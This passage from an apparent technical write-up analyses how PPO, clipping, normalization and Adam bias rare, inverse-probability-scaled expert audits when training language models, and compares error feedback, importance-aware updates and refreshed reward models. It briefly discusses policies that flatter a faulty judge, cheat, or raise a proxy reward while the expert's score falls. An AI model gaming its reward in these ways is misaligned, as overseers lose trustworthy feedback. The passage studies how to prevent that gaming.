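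*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) provides good evidence that the simpler method works with ordinary rewards. Its experiments trained language models on human preference data, with a reward model scoring every response. REINFORCE's win rate was 3.2 to 20.3 percentage points higher than PPO's across the models and datasets, and RLOO also outperformed PPO. Among the PPO settings, λ = 1, which removes bootstrapping, earned the highest reward. PPO's clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and turning it off made no meaningful difference.

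Ahmadian and colleagues attribute this to the pretrained model's strong starting point. The model concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step, so gradients are not very noisy, and reducing the noise doesn't justify adding bias. That explanation is weaker when audits are rare, because dividing by p adds noise that has nothing to do with the model. Their results therefore support removing PPO's extra steps, but they don't show that RLOO would train stably with rewards of 100.

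### Smaller changes to the settings

Earlier calculations suggest several changes that take only a few lines of code. The table shows which part of the expectation argument each change repairs.

| Change | What it repairs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Divide rewards by a number fixed in advance or computed from earlier batches | The divisor no longer depends on the current audits | An outdated number can make steps too large |
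| Set the reward clip above the largest legitimate total | The reward stays linear | Weaker protection against faulty rewards |
| Make one update per batch | PPO's ratio clip never acts, so the reward stays linear | Every update needs newly generated outputs |
| Audit a fixed number of outputs per batch | No premise, but it reduces noise | Batches must be large enough to contain a whole number of audits |
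| Raise Adam's β₂, or use AMSGrad | Steps become closer to linear in the gradient | The optimizer adapts slowly when gradients shrink |
| Replace Adam with SGD, with or without momentum | Steps become linear in the gradient | Nothing limits the length of a step |

The trainer can audit a fixed number of randomly chosen outputs without changing the average reward, because each output still has the same chance of an audit. At a rate of 1%, the trainer might pick exactly one output from every 100. In the flattery example, this reduces the number of audits needed for the same accuracy from about 245 to about 123. Every batch also gets a verdict, although in half of the batches the only verdict is on a plain answer.

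No single row is enough for code with several nonlinear steps, because a large reward can keep its influence through one step and lose it at the next.

### Saving what gradient clipping removes

Error feedback keeps the limit on step size but does not discard the excess. Elesedy and Hutter (2023), in *U-Clip*, save the clipped part of each gradient in a buffer Δ and add it to the next gradient:

uₜ = clip(gₜ + Δₜ)

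Δₜ₊₁ = gₜ + Δₜ − uₜ

The optimizer receives u instead of g. Over all steps, the sum of the u's differs from the sum of the g's only by what remains in the buffer. If the buffer stays bounded, the average bias shrinks towards zero as training continues.

In the earlier case, each update has one flattering answer, the gradient has length 1 for each unit of reward, and the clip is at 1. Ordinary clipping changes the average from the correct −0.9 to +0.089. With error feedback, an audited reward of −99.9 sends −1 to the optimizer and the remaining −98.9 to the buffer. Each later update adds the judge's +0.1 to the buffer and moves another −1 from the buffer to the optimizer, so the buffer empties after about 90 updates. If the policy barely changes in the meantime, the long-run average is −0.9.

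The clipping threshold has to exceed the average gradient. In this example, a threshold of 0.5 would let audits fill the buffer faster than the optimizer could empty it. Even with a threshold of 1, there is a 60% chance that another audit arrives within the 90 updates and its gradient has to wait. By the time the optimizer uses a saved gradient, the policy may no longer give the answer that produced it. The same problem arises when a late verdict has no probability ratio. The buffer also needs as much memory as a full gradient.

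Elesedy and Hutter illustrate the problem with a loss that is |4x − 1| with probability 1/4 and |x + 1| with probability 3/4. The average loss is lowest at x = 1/4. Clipping the slopes at 2 halves those of the first function, and the clipped slopes are those of a different problem, with its minimum at −1. In their test, clipped SGD went to −1, while SGD with error feedback found 1/4. Their proof covers convex losses with each parameter's gradient clipped separately. It does not cover clipping by norm, the usual choice for language models, though their image-classification experiments included it.

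*Differentially Private SGD Without Clipping Bias* (2023) uses error feedback to correct a similar constant bias in private training, but not every method of this kind suits audits. *Clip21* (2023) keeps a running estimate of the gradient and clips the difference between each new gradient and that estimate. This works well when gradients are exact and change slowly. With a clipping threshold of 1 in the flattery example, the estimate would stay at +0.1, fall to −0.9 after an audit, and return to +0.1 one update later. Its average would be about +0.09, almost the same as with ordinary clipping.

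### Importance-aware updates

A reward model or critic that learns from weighted verdicts has a different problem with large weights. Multiplying a gradient by 100 assumes that the gradient stays the same over the whole step, but it shrinks as the prediction approaches its target. Karampatziakis and Langford (2010), in *Online Importance Weight Aware Updates*, start from the principle that an example with weight h should have the same effect as h ordinary copies of it. They split the update into infinitely many tiny ones and recompute the gradient after each. For a linear model with squared error, the result has a simple form:

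new error = old error · exp(−h · η · ‖x‖²)

where η is the learning rate and x is the input.

Suppose a reward model predicts 0 for an answer that the expert scores −1, with a weight of 100, a learning rate of 0.1 and an input of length 1. Multiplying the gradient by 100 moves the prediction by 0.1 · 100 · 1 = 10, to −10, so the error grows from 1 to 9. The importance-aware update instead multiplies the error by exp(−10), which moves the prediction to −0.99995, and it can never overshoot, however large the weight.

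This stability introduces some bias. If the expert checked every answer, the same rule with a weight of 1 would move the prediction by 0.095 per answer. At an audit rate of 1%, it moves the prediction by almost 1 about once every hundred answers. That averages 0.01 per answer, about a tenth of the movement under full checking. With a learning rate of 0.001, the average movement is about 95% of what full checking would give, but ordinary weighting wouldn't overshoot at that learning rate either.

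In tests on four text-classification datasets, Karampatziakis and Langford found that importance weight aware updates improved predictions and made the choice of learning rate less critical. *Implicit Interpretation of Importance Weight Aware Updates* (2023) says that the method lacked strong theoretical guarantees. It interprets the updates as approximate implicit updates, which choose the new parameters by weighing the loss after the step against the distance moved.

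This protection does not extend to policies, because a policy gradient has no target at which to stop. In the example of a good answer and a better one, an audited reward of +100 raised the worse answer's probability from 50% to more than 99% in one step. Splitting that step into tiny ones would raise it only to about 90%. But with a penalty of −100, a single step would lower the probability from 50% to 0.7%, and tiny steps would lower it to about 0.01%. Splitting makes this change larger because ∇ log π for the penalized answer grows as the answer becomes less probable.

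### Learned reward models

The main alternative to scaling up audit rewards is to train a reward model on the expert's verdicts and use it to score every output. Its rewards are frequent and moderate in size, so the steps that distort rare audit rewards have little effect on them. However, the policy also learns from the reward model's errors.

For a verdict of size 1 at an audit rate of 1%, the scaled audit reward has a variance of 99. A reward model that is always wrong by 0.5 on a certain kind of output has a mean squared error of 0.25. Scaled rewards match that accuracy when averaged over about 400 similar outputs. Over more outputs they are more accurate, because the reward model's error does not average out. With only a few audits per kind of output, the reward model is much more accurate.

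A trainer can combine the two by using the model's prediction r̂ in place of the judge score in the earlier formula, which gives r̂ + A · (r − r̂)/p. This reward equals r on average even if the model is wrong, provided the current audit did not help train the model. Its variance is (r − r̂)² · (1 − p)/p, which is about 25 for an error of 0.5 and about 1 for an error of 0.1, so a better model makes the reward less noisy. The corrections are still large whenever the model is badly wrong, and the training code has to preserve their size.

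In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested reward models that they repeatedly updated with new expert labels. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for AI alignment experiments. Stronger models served as the expert, Claude Opus 4.1 for stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for plans. The expert scored each output and wrote a critique of it. A copy of the model in training served as the proxy, the cheap grader that supplied the rewards.

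Training directly on expert scores for up to about 100,000 samples raised the average score by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans. Ye and Benton measured how much of that gain each proxy recovered. A proxy that was never updated with the expert's feedback recovered 8% for stories and 39% for plans before the expert's scores began to fall.

| Task | How expert labels improved the proxy | Gain recovered | Reduction in expert labels |
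|---|---|---|---|
| stories | a written grading rubric | up to 35% | about 50 times fewer |
| stories | fine-tuning, fewest labels | about 80% | up to 20 times fewer |
| stories | fine-tuning, most labels | 100% | 3 times fewer |
| plans | a written grading rubric | about 35% | about 30 times fewer |
| plans | fine-tuning | 100% | 10 times fewer |

The fine-tuning setup for stories with the fewest labels used 3,000 at the start and 1,500 more every 500 steps. Each step used 64 outputs, so there was about one later label for every 21 training outputs. The training code normalized advantages within groups and used Adam, gradient clipping at 1.0 and a PPO clip of 0.2. All of these would distort scaled audits, but here every output had an ordinary reward.

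The expert's written critiques mattered a great deal. A proxy trained only on the expert's scores, with as many labels as the most expensive setup, stopped being useful within 200 steps of each update. The policy kept raising the proxy's reward while the expert's score fell. A scaled audit reward also reduces the expert's verdict to one number, so it loses the information in the critiques too. Choosing outputs on which the proxy was uncertain or disagreed with the expert produced no better grading prompts than random selection.

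These results make refreshed reward models a strong choice when a team can afford thousands of labels. They don't show that such models beat scaled audits, because no baseline used scaled audits. Ye and Benton also ran only one or two seeds per method on two tasks. In addition, a language model is more consistent and far cheaper than a human expert.

The repeated updates are necessary because a reward model becomes less reliable as the policy produces new kinds of output. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes weighting each old label by the ratio of the output's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that produced it. This requires no new labels, but long responses again make the ratios noisy, and reweighting cannot reveal new faults.

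### A test with hidden labels

The earlier test for bias compares the average update over many random selections of audits with the update under full checking. A team can run it without an expert on a task where a program can compute every correct verdict, such as the arithmetic puzzles that Li and colleagues used. The team adds a judge with a known fault and, in each repetition, gives the trainer only a random 1% of the correct verdicts.

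If the average parameter change points in a different direction from the change under full labeling, the team can turn off reward clipping, normalization, the ratio clip, gradient clipping and Adam one at a time to find the cause. If the two changes differ only in length, adjusting the learning rate may be enough.

The comparison needs many repetitions. Suppose the random part of each parameter change is ten times as long as the average change. After averaging over 100 repetitions, the remaining noise is as long as the average change, so even an unbiased procedure would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.71 with full labeling. After 10,000 repetitions, the similarity would be 0.995. Measuring how far each change moves the policy along the full-label direction takes fewer repetitions, because noise in all other directions doesn't affect the result.

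Adam needs a different test because its divisor depends on earlier audits. If every repetition starts from optimizer statistics collected under full labeling, the test will miss most of Adam's bias. The team can instead hold the policy fixed for several thousand updates, let Adam's averages adjust to rare audits, and add up the parameter changes Adam would have made. The team should do the same with full labels for comparison.

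Some evidence suggests that a test at a fixed policy predicts what happens in training. Li and colleagues calculated the total advantage of cheating responses on a fixed set of outputs from the start of each run. The sign of this total correctly predicted whether training would suppress cheating in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 runs for which they had registered predictions in advance. However, its size did not reliably predict which audit rule would produce the better model.

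Ye and Benton found a clearer limit when they used gradients to estimate how much each update would change the expert's score. The estimates were usually too optimistic and mostly predicted improvement even when the score was falling, possibly because problems such as incoherent or overlong text can make scores collapse suddenly. So a team whose code passes the hidden-label test should also train complete models with hidden labels and with full labels, using several random seeds, before relying on an expert whose missing verdicts nobody can look up.
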